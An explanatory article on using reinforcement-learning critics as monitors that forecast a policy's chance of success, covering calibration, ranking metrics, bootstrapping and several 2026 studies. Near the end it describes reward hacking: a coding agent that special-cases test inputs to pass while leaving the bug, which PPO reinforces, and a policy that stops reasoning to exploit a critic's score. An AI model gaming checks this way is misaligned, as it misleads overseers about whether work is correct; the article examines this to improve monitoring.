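# Can a learned value function serve as a trustworthy monitor of a policy's own reliability

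## Policies, value functions and what makes a forecast trustworthy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Many standard methods train both a policy, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which predicts how much reward the policy will collect from its current state onwards. The critic is used to make training more efficient, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking the Critic* that developers discard it once training ends.

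A human overseer would also like a running prediction of how well a system will do. Suppose the critic outputs 0.2 halfway through a job, and jobs with that output do succeed a fifth of the time. The overseer can then stop the job, check it or hand it to a person before a mistake does much harm. Whether the overseer should trust the number depends on exactly what it estimates and on which of several meanings of "accurate" the overseer has in mind.

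### One maths problem, token by token

Suppose a language model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, but 10 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60. The usual mistake is to count those 10 numbers twice and answer 70.

The model writes its solution one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The policy is the model itself, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token. The state is the information available to the policy at each step, which is the question plus the solution so far. The solution so far is called the prefix. An action is the choice of a token. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the question to the final answer. Two rollouts on the same question can differ because the policy samples tokens at random from its probabilities.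 The only reward comes at the end, when a verifier, here a program that compares the final answer with 60, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The same terms apply to a robot, with camera images in the state, motor commands as actions, and a check at the end on whether the cup is on the shelf.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s:

V(s) = E[G | s]

G, the return, is the total reward from this point to the end of the rollout, and the expectation is an average over all the ways the policy might continue. With a single reward at the end and no discounting of later rewards, G is either 1 or 0, so the average is easy to work out:

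V(s) = 1 × P(success | s) + 0 × P(failure | s) = P(success | s)

The value of a half-written solution is the probability that the policy writing it will reach the right answer if it continues from there. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *TPPO*, a paper on critics for mathematical reasoning, and also measured the value by brute force. They took prefixes at nine points in each solution, had the policy finish each one up to 128 times, and counted the successes. Checking two critics at five stages of training this way took about 5.9 million continuations, which helps explain why people want a learned estimate that takes less compute.

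Suppose, using invented numbers, that after the prefix "There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5", the policy subtracts the overlap in 60% of rollouts. Rollouts that subtract it succeed 90% of the time. Those that skip it succeed only 15% of the time, when the model corrects the slip later. The value of the prefix is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6. A true value is the average of the values one step later. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for robot rollouts. A correct forecast can jump up or down during an attempt, but it has no predictable drift.

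A value can be read as a probability of success only under certain conditions, and real systems don't always meet them. If the designers discount later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per token, a certain success 1,000 tokens away has a value of only about 0.37. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that in language-model training, the predicted return usually has penalties subtracted from it for the policy's drift away from the model it started as. A critic trained on that return predicts reward minus penalties, which is not a probability. "Success" also means whatever the verifier accepts, so if the verifier checks only the final number, a lucky guess of 60 counts as a full success.

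The value function is also specific to one policy. A better policy has a higher chance of success from the same prefix, so every training update changes the value the critic should predict.

### The critic, and what PPO does with it

A critic is a learned estimate of the value function, and V̂ stands for its output. In language models it is often a value head, a small output layer on top of the network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual form. The value head takes the hidden state, which is the list of numbers the network computes at each token, multiplies it by a list of learned weights, and adds a constant to produce one number per token. The value head can share the policy's network or sit on a separate copy of the model. This form doesn't keep the output between 0 and 1, but some designs, including the robot model by Wu and colleagues, add a final function that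 does.

Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's output at each token and the return that followed. In the example, the target is 1 for every prefix of a successful rollout and 0 for every prefix of a failed one. Although each target is only 0 or 1, the squared error is smallest on average when the critic outputs the true success rate from that prefix.

During training, the critic helps determine which actions deserve credit. The best-known method that uses a critic is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The policy produces a batch of rollouts, and PPO estimates an advantage for every action in them, which is how much better that action was than the policy's average behaviour from the same state. PPO then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and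 lowers the probability of the others. It clips the objective to keep any one update from going too far. With the common setting of 0.2, moving an action's probability more than about 20% in the favoured direction doesn't improve the objective any further. The critic trains on the same batch, and the updated policy then produces the next one.

The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. When the action is a token, the next state is just the old prefix with the token added, so the advantage is the change in the probability of success. If the choice about the overlap is treated as a single action, subtracting it has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.30, and skipping it has an advantage of 0.15 − 0.6 = −0.45. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) gives the general rule that a token has a positive advantage exactly when it makes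 a correct solution more likely.

PPO has no access to the true values, so it has to estimate the advantage from one rollout and the critic's outputs. The standard recipe comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the one-step surprise

δ_t = r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. It then adds up the surprises from step t onwards, multiplying the one that lies k steps ahead by (γλ)^k. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the result leans on the critic. At λ = 0 the estimate for a token in mid-solution is the difference between two neighbouring critic outputs, so any error in that difference goes straight into the update. At λ = 1, with no discounting, the intermediate outputs cancel and what remains is the outcome minus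 the critic's output:

Â_t = R − V̂(s_t)

Suppose the critic correctly outputs 0.6 at the fork. A rollout that ends in success gives the action an estimate of +0.4, and one that ends in failure gives it −0.6. Over many rollouts, the estimates for subtracting the overlap average 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.30, which is the true advantage. If the critic instead outputs 0.2, which is badly wrong, the averages become +0.70 for subtracting and −0.05 for skipping. Both have gone up by 0.4, and since probabilities have to sum to one, a constant added to every action's advantage cancels out of the average update. Schulman, Moritz and their co-authors show more generally that at λ = 1 the expected update is right however inaccurate the critic is, although a bad critic makes individual updates noisier.

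In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the outputs of a fully trained critic on a small grid-world game, and the policy's performance fell steadily as the noise grew, until it collapsed. A critic whose outputs are all too high by the same amount does far less harm to training, but it seriously misleads an overseer who reads those outputs as probabilities. A successful training run is therefore weak evidence that the critic's outputs mean what they appear to mean.

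Some systems have no critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead samples several attempts at the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. If five of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.625 and every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, +0.375 before rescaling. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well without one, citing memory, simplicity and unreliable value estimates. Critics have since become somewhat more popular again. Across more than 1,200 training runs, Wei's team found that PPO, which uses a critic, was generally ahead when each update used few rollouts. GRPO caught up as the batches grew, but needed larger batches to do so on longer and more complex tasks. Long tasks are also where an overseer would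 most want a forecast, so critics may be most worth training where their forecasts would be most useful.

### Three forecasters and two hundred tasks

"Accurate" can mean several things for a probability forecast. Suppose a policy attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It succeeds on 90 of the easy tasks and 30 of the hard ones, or 60% overall. Three forecasters each predict the probability of success beforehand. Forecaster A gives 0.6 for every task. Forecaster B gives 0.9 for easy tasks and 0.3 for hard ones. Forecaster C gives 0.99 for easy tasks and 0.8 for hard ones.

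| Forecaster | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Brier score | AUC | Calibration error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.295 | 0.20 |

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A is perfectly calibrated: of the tasks it gives 0.6, 60% succeed. B is too. C is off by 0.09 on the easy tasks and by 0.5 on the hard ones, and the average of those gaps, 0.295, is its calibration error. (With real data the forecasts take many values, so evaluators sort them into bins and compare average forecast with success rate in each bin, which gives the expected calibration error or ECE. A variant called smECE uses smoothing in place of bins.)

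The AUC measures only how well the forecasts rank successes above failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The 120 successes and 80 failures form 9,600 pairs. In 6,300 of them, the success is an easy task and the failure a hard one, so B ranks them correctly. B's forecasts tie in another 3,000 and are in the wrong order in 300, so its AUC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.81. C ranks the tasks in the same order as B, so its AUC is the same. For A, every pair ties, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

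The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and it depends on both properties. B has the best score, 0.15. C's forecasts separate easy tasks from hard ones and A's don't, but C still scores worse than A because its overconfidence on the hard tasks raises its score by more than the separation lowers it.

People who train critics mostly watch explained variance, which is

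EV = 1 − Var(G − V̂) / Var(G)

*Le Critique* (2026) explains that one on this scale means perfect prediction and zero means no better than predicting a constant. Negative values are common early in training. The critic that Li and colleagues trained on mathematics started at −32 and climbed to about 0.55. Pan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the critic's errors, the sign of this number determines whether the critic lowers or raises the noise in the advantages compared with a simple batch average. The measure therefore suits the critic's role in training very well.

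Explained variance suits monitoring less well because it ignores a constant offset. Forecaster C is too high by 0.295 on average, yet its explained variance is +0.20, better than A's zero, while its Brier score is worse than A's. If the formula used mean squared error in place of the variance of the errors, C would score −0.16. A training team looking at its usual dashboard would therefore prefer C to A, even though A would be better for an overseer who took the outputs at face value.

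If the overseer steps in whenever the forecast is below 0.5, B catches 70 of the 80 failures but also triggers 30 interventions on hard tasks that would have succeeded. With C, the overseer never steps in. C can be corrected, because anyone with a sample of past results can see that a forecast of 0.8 corresponds to a success rate of 0.3 and move the threshold. A can't be corrected, because it contains no information about which tasks will fail. Correcting C is still difficult because the correction has to be right for the critic and policy actually in use. Li and colleagues looked for the best cut-off between success and failure at nine stages of one critic's training and found values from 0.462 to 1.082, the latter above any possible probability, even though the critic ranked attempts well throughout.

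### What a monitor needs beyond good averages

B looks close to ideal in the table, but it would be a poor monitor for some purposes because its forecast depends only on the type of task. It forecasts 0.3 for every attempt at the 100 hard tasks, so its AUC within that group is 0.5. On the maths problem, a critic like B would output 0.6 for the question and keep outputting 0.6 whether the model subtracted the overlap or forgot to. An overseer would learn that the question is moderately hard, but not how this attempt is going.

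Li and colleagues measured how much of a real critic's performance comes from recognizing hard problems. They cut 1,024 rollouts, eight on each of 128 problems, at increasing lengths and tested how well the critic's output predicted the final result. After 256 tokens, the overall AUC was 0.958. Among attempts at the same problem, the AUC started near chance and rose to 0.84 by 4,096 tokens. The early forecast therefore mostly reflected the problem's difficulty. An overseer can use such a forecast to send hard problems to a person from the start, but the 0.958 figure overstates how soon the critic can spot an attempt going wrong.

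A warning is most useful when it comes early enough to act on. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) estimates the same conditional probability of a correct answer from a model's hidden states and uses it to decide, partway through the reasoning, whether to abandon the attempt. A score that becomes informative only at the last token can still be used to screen answers, but it comes too late to save computation or to prevent damage by an agent that deletes files or moves a robot arm.

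A critic's score also depends on what information it had. Some training methods give the critic privileged inputs that the policy does not see, such as a reference solution, and *Le Critique* found that such inputs raised explained variance in every environment tested. A reference solution is usually unavailable in deployment, so a privileged critic's high score does not show that it would work as well as a monitor.

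Suppose conditions change, and on a new batch of tasks the policy succeeds 60% of the time on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, while B keeps forecasting 0.9 and 0.3. Its AUC falls only from 0.81 to 0.77, but its calibration error rises from zero to 0.25. B still works almost as well for an overseer who needs the worst cases at the top of a review queue. But an overseer who promised that jobs above 0.85 would succeed at least 85% of the time has broken that promise, and can't tell from the forecasts alone.

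Researchers disagree about whether critics can meet these demands. Wu and colleagues build on the view that a critic is a forecaster by construction, because final outcomes alone define a success probability at every earlier step and training can recover it. Others hold that critics are too inaccurate in practice. Wang and colleagues provide evidence for this view, finding that standard PPO critics did no better than random guessing at predicting whether the chance of success had risen or fallen between two points in a solution. Still others expect a policy to exploit whatever scores it. When Li and colleagues used their critic's raw output as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning because shorter answers scored higher. Some consider verbalized confidence, a probability of being right that the model writes as part of its answer, the better signal because developers can train it directly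 with a reward that is highest on average for honest probabilities.

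## Why a critic trained on outcomes should forecast success

A pass-or-fail reward does not discourage a policy from bluffing, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution. The critic, however, is penalised for predicting too high or too low, and its expected loss is lowest when it predicts the true probability of success. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, therefore argue that a PPO critic "naturally converges to the probability of success". PPO already trains a critic, so this forecast is a by-product of training. On competition maths, they found it a strong baseline for estimating confidence.

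### The forecast with the lowest expected error

Let Y be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, let p be the true probability of success from state s, and let f be the critic's output there. The expected squared error is

E[(f − Y)² | s] = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't contain f, so no forecast can reduce it. The other term is zero only when f = p. In the counting problem, where the policy had a 60% chance of success before it dealt with the overlap, an output of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.33 for an output of 0.9 and 0.40 for an output of 1. The average of this squared error over many states is the Brier score, so a critic that learns from 0-or-1 outcomes by squared error is minimizing a Brier score.

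Calibration follows even when the critic has limited information. A critic that receives only the question does best by predicting the policy's average success rate on that question. Like forecaster B, this critic is calibrated but can't tell a good attempt from a bad one.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, use a standard formula to separate these two properties. If F is the forecast and η(F) is the actual success rate among cases with that forecast, then

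Brier score = E[(F − η(F))²] + E[η(F)(1 − η(F))]

The first term measures miscalibration. The second is small when the forecasts sort attempts into groups that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. For the overconfident forecaster C, who gave 0.99 to easy tasks and 0.8 to hard ones, the terms are 0.13 and 0.15. For the calibrated forecaster B, the first term is 0 and the second is still 0.15, because B sorts the tasks the same way. Francis-Meretzki's team apply the formula at every step of a robot's attempt and prove that the value function is the forecast with the lowest Brier score.

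The forecast has to learn from final outcomes, not just from how sure the policy is of each action. Suppose a robot learned by imitating people who opened and closed the gripper at random while the arm was empty. The policy will be very unsure whether to open the empty gripper, but the choice doesn't affect the task. The robot model OpenVLA was tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. On tasks in the training set, its highest action probability had a Brier score of 0.395 as a forecast of success, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5. A small network that took the same action probabilities as input, but learned from final outcomes, scored 0.191 on those tasks.

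### Passing the outcome backwards

Labelling every step with the final outcome is correct on average but noisy. If a solution is correct until its last line, every prefix still gets the label 0. Engineers often use the critic's own forecast one step later as the label instead, which is called bootstrapping or temporal-difference learning.

Bootstrapping seems circular, since the critic learns from its own guesses. Wu and colleagues, in their work on robots, justify it with two theorems. The first, already met in the counting problem, is that a true value is the average of the values one step later:

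E[V(s_{t+1}) | s_t] = V(s_t)

The one-line proof is that averaging first over everything that could happen after the next step, and then over the next step itself, gives the same answer as averaging over everything at once.

The second theorem works backwards from the end of the attempt. At the last step the outcome is known, so the forecast is 1 or 0. One step earlier, the output with the lowest squared error is the average of that final forecast, which is the probability of success. The same argument applies to each earlier step. The best bootstrapped forecast is therefore the same at every step as the best forecast learned directly from outcomes.

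The advantage of bootstrapping is less noisy labels. At the fork in the counting problem, the outcome labels are 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.24. The bootstrapped labels are 0.9 if the policy subtracts the overlap and 0.15 if it doesn't, which gives a variance of 0.135. The difference of 0.105 is the variance due to chance after the fork, which bootstrapping removes from the labels.

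The theorem assumes that each later forecast is exactly right. A real network's later forecasts contain errors, and bootstrapping copies them into earlier steps. Wu and colleagues' model, eVTA₀, estimates success from a task description and the last few camera views. It is trained on labels from a slowly updated copy of itself, and longer gaps between updates generally made its outputs worse.

The comparison of the two kinds of label on LIBERO gave a mixed result. With bootstrapping, the output rose much more consistently during successful demonstrations, scoring 0.84 on a measure of this, against 0.37 with outcome labels. But the squared error of the final forecast was slightly lower with outcome labels, at 0.04 against 0.06. Consistent rise is also an odd test for a probability, because if a policy nearly always succeeds at a task, the correct forecast is close to 1 from the start and has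 little room to rise.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues measured the Brier score over the whole attempt, which is a better test. They compared bootstrapping with ordinary training on outcomes for six pairings of a robot model with a set of tasks. In a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, bootstrapping gave a lower (better) score in all six on tasks from the training set. The largest improvement roughly halved the score, from 0.123 to 0.061. In a simpler network with no memory, bootstrapping helped in only two of the six. Bootstrapping is a sound way to learn a success probability, but whether it beats ordinary training on outcomes depends on the network.

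### A critic reused as a confidence score

In *From Critic to Confidence*, Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly by keeping the critic after training and using its output as a confidence score. Their method, CARE-PPO, is for questions with numerical answers. In one task, a language model estimates the carbohydrates in a meal from an everyday description. People with diabetes need to know this amount when they choose an insulin dose. In the other task, the model estimates the price of a household appliance from its product listing.

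A numerical answer can be slightly wrong or badly wrong, so they used rewards that fall as the error grows. The linear version is simply minus the absolute error. The Gaussian version is

R = 8 × exp(−error² / (2 × 10²))

Dividing the critic's output by 8 gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. An error of 7.5 grams corresponds to about 0.75, and an error of 30 grams to about 0.01. For comparison, they trained models with a binary reward for answers within 7.5 grams or 5 dollars. They didn't discount later rewards, so the critic's target at every token was the final reward.

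The critic was compared with two kinds of baseline. The first was verbalized confidence, where the model wrote a confidence estimate either with its answer or when asked afterwards. The second used token probabilities, either the average probability of the answer's tokens or how widely the model spread its probability over alternative tokens.

Their measure was the area under the sparsification error (AUSE). To compute it, they discarded the answers with the lowest confidence first and tracked the average error of the rest. They then repeated this in the ideal order, discarding the answers with the largest actual errors first. The AUSE is the area between the two curves, so lower is better, and zero means the confidence order matches the ideal order.

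The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model with the Gaussian reward. Each baseline column shows the better of the two methods. Training covered only English meal descriptions and appliances, so the other languages and the electronics are unfamiliar inputs.

| Test | Average error | AUSE, verbalized | AUSE, token probabilities | AUSE, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals in English | 10.42 g | 4.00 | 4.56 | 2.58 |
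| Meals in five other languages | 24.61 g | 12.23 | 9.17 | 5.76 |
| Appliances | $13.60 | 8.36 | 9.75 | 2.52 |
| Electronics | $15.79 | 12.06 | 10.25 | 3.66 |

The critic had the lowest AUSE in all four tests, and also with the other two rewards and with a smaller 4-billion-parameter model. The closest result was for the smaller model with the linear reward on meals in other languages, where the critic scored 7.14 and the best baseline scored 8.62.

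By a rough measure, the critic ordered the answers about as well in new languages as in English, even though its AUSE rose. AUSE is in the same units as the errors, so it goes up when the answers get worse even if the ordering is just as good, and the answers in new languages were more than twice as far off. Divided by the average error, the critic's AUSE went from 0.25 to 0.23 on meals and from 0.19 to 0.23 on prices.

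The binary reward is the most relevant to monitoring because it makes the critic's target a probability, the chance that the answer is within tolerance. The critic trained on it did nearly as well on familiar inputs, with an AUSE of 2.93 on meals and 2.94 on appliances for the larger model. With the smaller model, it beat the Gaussian critic on both kinds of unfamiliar input.

However, AUSE measures only ranking, not calibration, so halving every confidence score would leave it unchanged. Dhaliwal and colleagues report no calibration measure, so their results don show whether the critic's scores were accurate as probabilities, even on familiar inputs. The comparison also somewhat favours the critic, because they chose the version of it with the best AUSE and none of the baselines was trained to express confidence. Those choices probably can't explain the whole gap on appliance prices, where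 the best baseline's AUSE was more than three times the critic's.

### Forecasts from the policy's own hidden states

A separate critic for a large language model is usually about as big as the policy, which roughly doubles the resources needed for training. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, tried forecasting success from the policy's own hidden states instead. Their method, POISE, uses a probe, a small model that estimates a quantity from another network's internal activity. The probe is a linear regression whose inputs are the policy's hidden states at the end of the question and at the end of its reasoning, and a measure of how uncertain the policy was about each token.

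Tests of the probe covered mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following, with four language models of up to about 120 billion parameters. They compared the probe's output with the policy's actual success rate over eight attempts at each question. The probe was competitive with a separately trained critic as large as the policy, and often more accurate. It also worked well in training. A model trained with POISE averaged 50.1 over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for one trained with PPO and a full critic.

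The accuracy comparison wasn't quite even, because the probe had information from a completed attempt and the critic didn't. There is still good evidence that a policy's hidden states contain much of the information needed for a forecast. However, Choi and colleagues report average error and correlation, not calibration.

The probe in POISE reads one attempt, but it is trained to predict the average reward of the *other* attempts at the same question. It therefore learns how likely the policy is to solve the question, whereas an overseer would want to know whether this particular attempt is correct.

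Choi and colleagues did this deliberately. During training, the forecast acts as a baseline that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. If the forecast for a correct attempt already reflects that it is correct, and comes out at 0.95, the attempt gets credit of only 0.05. They avoided the problem by sampling two attempts at each question and using each one to supply the other's baseline. When each attempt supplied its own, the benchmark score fell from 50.1 to 40.7. Knowledge of how the current attempt turned out is exactly what a monitor needs, but it ruins a training baseline. (A standard PPO critic avoids the conflict because its forecast at each token uses only the text before that token.)

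### What the argument assumes

The derivation identifies the best possible forecast. A real critic will come close to it only under certain conditions.

The critic must be trained on outcomes from the policy it will monitor. General ability at the task is not enough. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, a much stronger model, to estimate how likely a smaller model was to finish its own partial solutions to maths problems. GPT-5 did poorly without enough information about the smaller model. Similarly, a maths teacher can see that an unfamiliar student's half-finished proof is fixable without knowing whether the student will fix it. Wu and colleagues update eVTA₀ with new attempts as the robot's policy changes. A new time limit, a new tool or a different way of sampling tokens can also change the chance of success, even if the network stays the same.

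The training data must also cover the states that the policy will meet. Training minimizes the critic's average loss, so rare states have little effect on it. If one state in 10,000 is dangerous and the critic is wrong by 0.5 on all such states, its Brier score rises by only 0.000025. States that never appear in training have no effect on the loss. If every training attempt succeeds, a critic that always outputs 1 gets a perfect score. Wu and colleagues see a related problem in robot reward models trained mainly on expert demonstrations. In one failed attempt, such a model kept giving high scores after the robot had gone wrong. The language and product tests by Dhaliwal and colleagues are encouraging, but the derivation does not guarantee their result.

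The critic must be able to represent the value function, and a bigger network may not be enough. Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to forecast the success of one fixed policy, repeating each size ten times. The errors were about the same at every size and varied sharply between repeats. Shan's team suggest this is because a standard critic produces its number in a single pass through the network, which limits how many computations it can do in sequence. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, some value functions need more sequential computations than that. The team then trained critics to write out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, and those critics improved with size.

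The theory concerns worst cases, so it doesn't prove that ordinary maths problems reach the limit. But the experiment shows that the right training target is not enough. Wu and colleagues found something similar on simulated robot tasks. They trained a policy using PPO with a binary reward and no discounting, so its critic had exactly the same target as eVTA₀. After 1,280 practice episodes, the critic did worse than eVTA₀ on all four of their measures.

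### When the reward is not the same as success

The last condition is that the reward equals success. Many training set-ups deliberately use a reward that differs from success, for good reasons unrelated to forecasting.

With discounting, a low output from the critic can mean that success is either unlikely or far away. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a certain success 240 steps away has the same value, 0.09, as a 9% chance of success on the next step. An overseer who sees only the critic's output can't distinguish these cases, which call for opposite responses.

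Penalties cause a similar problem. Besides the penalty for drift, which they measure by KL divergence, developers often subtract a small amount for each token to keep answers short. If c and β are the sizes of the two penalties, the value becomes

V(s) = P(success | s) − c × E[tokens still to come | s] − β × E[drift still to come | s]

Suppose the length penalty is 0.0001 per token and there is no drift penalty. A solution with an 80% chance of success and 3,000 tokens to go has a value of 0.5, the same as a nearly finished solution with a 50% chance. The bias also shrinks during an attempt because fewer penalties remain, so the critic's output can rise steadily while the chance of success stays the same.

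Shaped rewards, which give partial credit along the way, change the meaning of the output more. With the Gaussian reward in CARE-PPO, a confidence of 0.75 could mean that the estimate is certain to be off by about 7.5 grams, or that it has a 75% chance of being exactly right and a 25% chance of being far off. The second case is far more dangerous for someone about to inject insulin.

Even a reward built from success probabilities can have this effect. Wu and colleagues give the robot a reward at each step equal to eVTA₀'s forecast minus 1. They subtract the 1 because the forecast alone would reward every extra step, which could favour longer attempts. A critic trained on this reward predicts the negative of the summed failure probabilities over the remaining steps. Without discounting, its value is −10 both for 100 more steps at a forecast of 0.9 and for 20 more steps at 0.5.

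They also change some of the labels for eVTA₀ itself. A failed attempt that resembles a successful one gets a label between 0 and 1, on the grounds that a near miss shouldn't count as a total failure. This may help training, but it pushes the forecast above the true success rate. If half of all attempts succeed and the failures have an average label of 0.4, the output that best fits the labels is 0.7.

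Developers can avoid most of these problems by training a second output on the 0-or-1 outcome, with no discounting or penalties, and using that output for monitoring. The training algorithm can keep using the original critic.

A second output doesn't help if the verifier is wrong. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug, and the reward is 1 if the program passes its tests. A real fix passes 70% of the time. The agent can also write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This leaves the bug in place but passes 99% of the time. A perfect critic outputs 0.7 for the real fix and 0.99 for the code that cheats, because its target is the chance of passing the tests. If the agent cheats one time in ten, the value before it chooses is 0.73. Cheating then has an advantage of +0.26, so PPO makes it more common.

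In general, the gap between what a perfect critic forecasts and what the overseer wants to know is

P(accepted | s) − P(correct | s) = P(accepted but wrong | s) − P(correct but rejected | s)

More data and a larger critic do nothing to close this gap. They only make the critic better at forecasting the verifier's mistakes.

The linear reward in CARE-PPO has a milder flaw of this kind. A response with no number scored −500, while the smaller model's average error lowered its score by only about 11 points. A critic that predicts this reward accurately will rate a guess far above a reply explaining that the meal description is too vague to estimate. Dhaliwal and colleagues later gave their models 500 requests unrelated to food. The smaller model gave a carbohydrate estimate for 29% of them when trained with the linear reward, 8% with the Gaussian reward and 1% with the binary one. They suspect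 the large penalty is partly responsible, although the same model had given such estimates 33% of the time before any of this training.

An ordinary calibration test won't reveal a flawed reward, because the test usually takes its outcomes from the same verifier that supplies the reward. In the coding example, 99% of the attempts rated 0.99 do pass the tests, so the critic looks perfectly calibrated. To find the problem, someone has to check a sample of the accepted programs another way, such as by running new tests the agent couldn't have prepared for.

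## Why critics can be accurate overall and wrong about particular steps

Even when the reward matches success exactly, a critic can forecast well on average and still miss the step that ruins an attempt. Such doubts helped persuade developers to train language models without critics. VinePPO, a 2024 variant of PPO, replaces the critic's output with the policy's success rate over several continuations of the same partial solution. This is the brute-force measurement described earlier, known as a Monte Carlo estimate because it averages over random samples.

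A Monte Carlo estimate has no systematic error, because it measures the policy's own success rate, but it is noisy with few samples. At the fork in the counting problem, where the true value is 0.6, the standard error is 0.12 with 16 continuations and 0.04 with 128. Sampling continuations also takes computation, and if an agent sends emails or moves money, an overseer can't have it try the rest of the job 16 times to see how often it succeeds.

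Besides needing extra compute and giving unreliable estimates, critics had a reputation for making training unstable on long solutions. Li and colleagues attribute this instability to how developers updated the policy. In 23 of their 29 runs with several policy updates per batch, the randomness of the policy's outputs either collapsed or grew out of control. With one update per batch, this happened in 8 of 45 runs, and in none of the 25 that used 1,024 rollouts per batch. The runs also differed in other ways, such as the starting model and the reward, but the contrast is large. It suggests that much of the instability came from the update method rather than the critics, but it doesn't show that critics' estimates are accurate.

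### Which way did the chance of success move?

Step-by-step comparisons of critics with Monte Carlo estimates provide the most damaging evidence. In one solution examined by Wang and colleagues, the policy correctly reached the equation sin²x = 0, then wrote that the only solution was x = 0. This is wrong because the sine is zero at every multiple of π. According to the Monte Carlo estimates, the step lowered the chance of success by 0.992, from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The critic's output rose by 0.036, so an overseer watching it would have seen a slight improvement.

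To find out how common such mistakes are, they compared the critic's output with Monte Carlo estimates at nine points in each solution and checked whether the two rose or fell together between consecutive points. Early in training they agreed 50.34% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. By the last checkpoint, agreement had fallen to 45.91%. The questions came from the training set, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the result.

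Noise in the Monte Carlo estimates explains some of the disagreement. With 128 continuations at each point, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of up to about 0.06. A true change of 0.02 will often appear to go the wrong way, so even a perfect critic would score below 100%. However, leaving out the noisiest comparisons barely improves the result. In a separate test with the policy held fixed, a standard critic scored 50.51% on all measured changes and 51.19% on those larger than one standard error.

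The fall during training is harder to interpret than the low level. At the first checkpoint, 67.5% of the intervals between points had any measured change in the chance of success, compared with 48.6% at the last. The results at the two checkpoints therefore cover different mixes of cases, which could explain some of the fall.

A critic can perform well overall and still do little better than chance at judging individual steps. Suppose its outputs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. These errors add only 0.01 to its Brier score, so the critic still looks accurate overall. But the error in the difference between two outputs has a standard deviation of 0.14. If a step lowers the chance of success by 0.02, the critic's output moves in the right direction only about 56% of the time. If the step lowers it by 0.3, the output does so about 98% of the time.

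Missing a collapse of 0.992 matters far more to an overseer than missing a change of 0.02. The agreement figures pool large and small changes, so they don't show how often critics miss a collapse.

A critic's errors on particular steps matter less for PPO than for an overseer. With λ = 1, the errors average out over many rollouts, but an overseer watches a single attempt and doesn't yet know its outcome.

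### Decisions far from the outcome

Agents that take many actions pose a related problem, because a critic has to judge early decisions long before their results are known. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested standard PPO critics in two simulated environments: ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores through text commands, and WebShop, where it shops online. They paused the agent partway through a task, sampled several possible next actions and played each one out several times to estimate its Monte Carlo value. They then used these values to check whether the critic ranked the better action of a pair higher.

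They then divided the decisions into thirds by how many steps remained. In both environments, explained variance and ranking accuracy were lower for decisions further from the end. In the furthest third, ranking accuracy was close to chance. It improved overall during training, but unevenly. The critic's prediction error fell at first and later rose.

Early decisions are hard to judge because so much can happen between them and the outcome. Suppose one action leads to success 50% of the time and another 55%. An experimenter would need about 800 attempts with each to separate them by two standard errors. A critic in training rarely gets even two attempts from exactly the same situation, so it has to generalize from similar ones.

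A critic's absolute error can grow towards the end of a solution even if its early forecasts were no more useful. Wang and colleagues found that their improved critic's error grew in this way on competition maths problems. Near the end, the true chance of success is usually close to 0 or 1, so a cautious forecast of 0.6 is far off. At the start, attempts at the same problem have similar chances of success, so a critic can achieve a low error just by forecasting the average for that problem.

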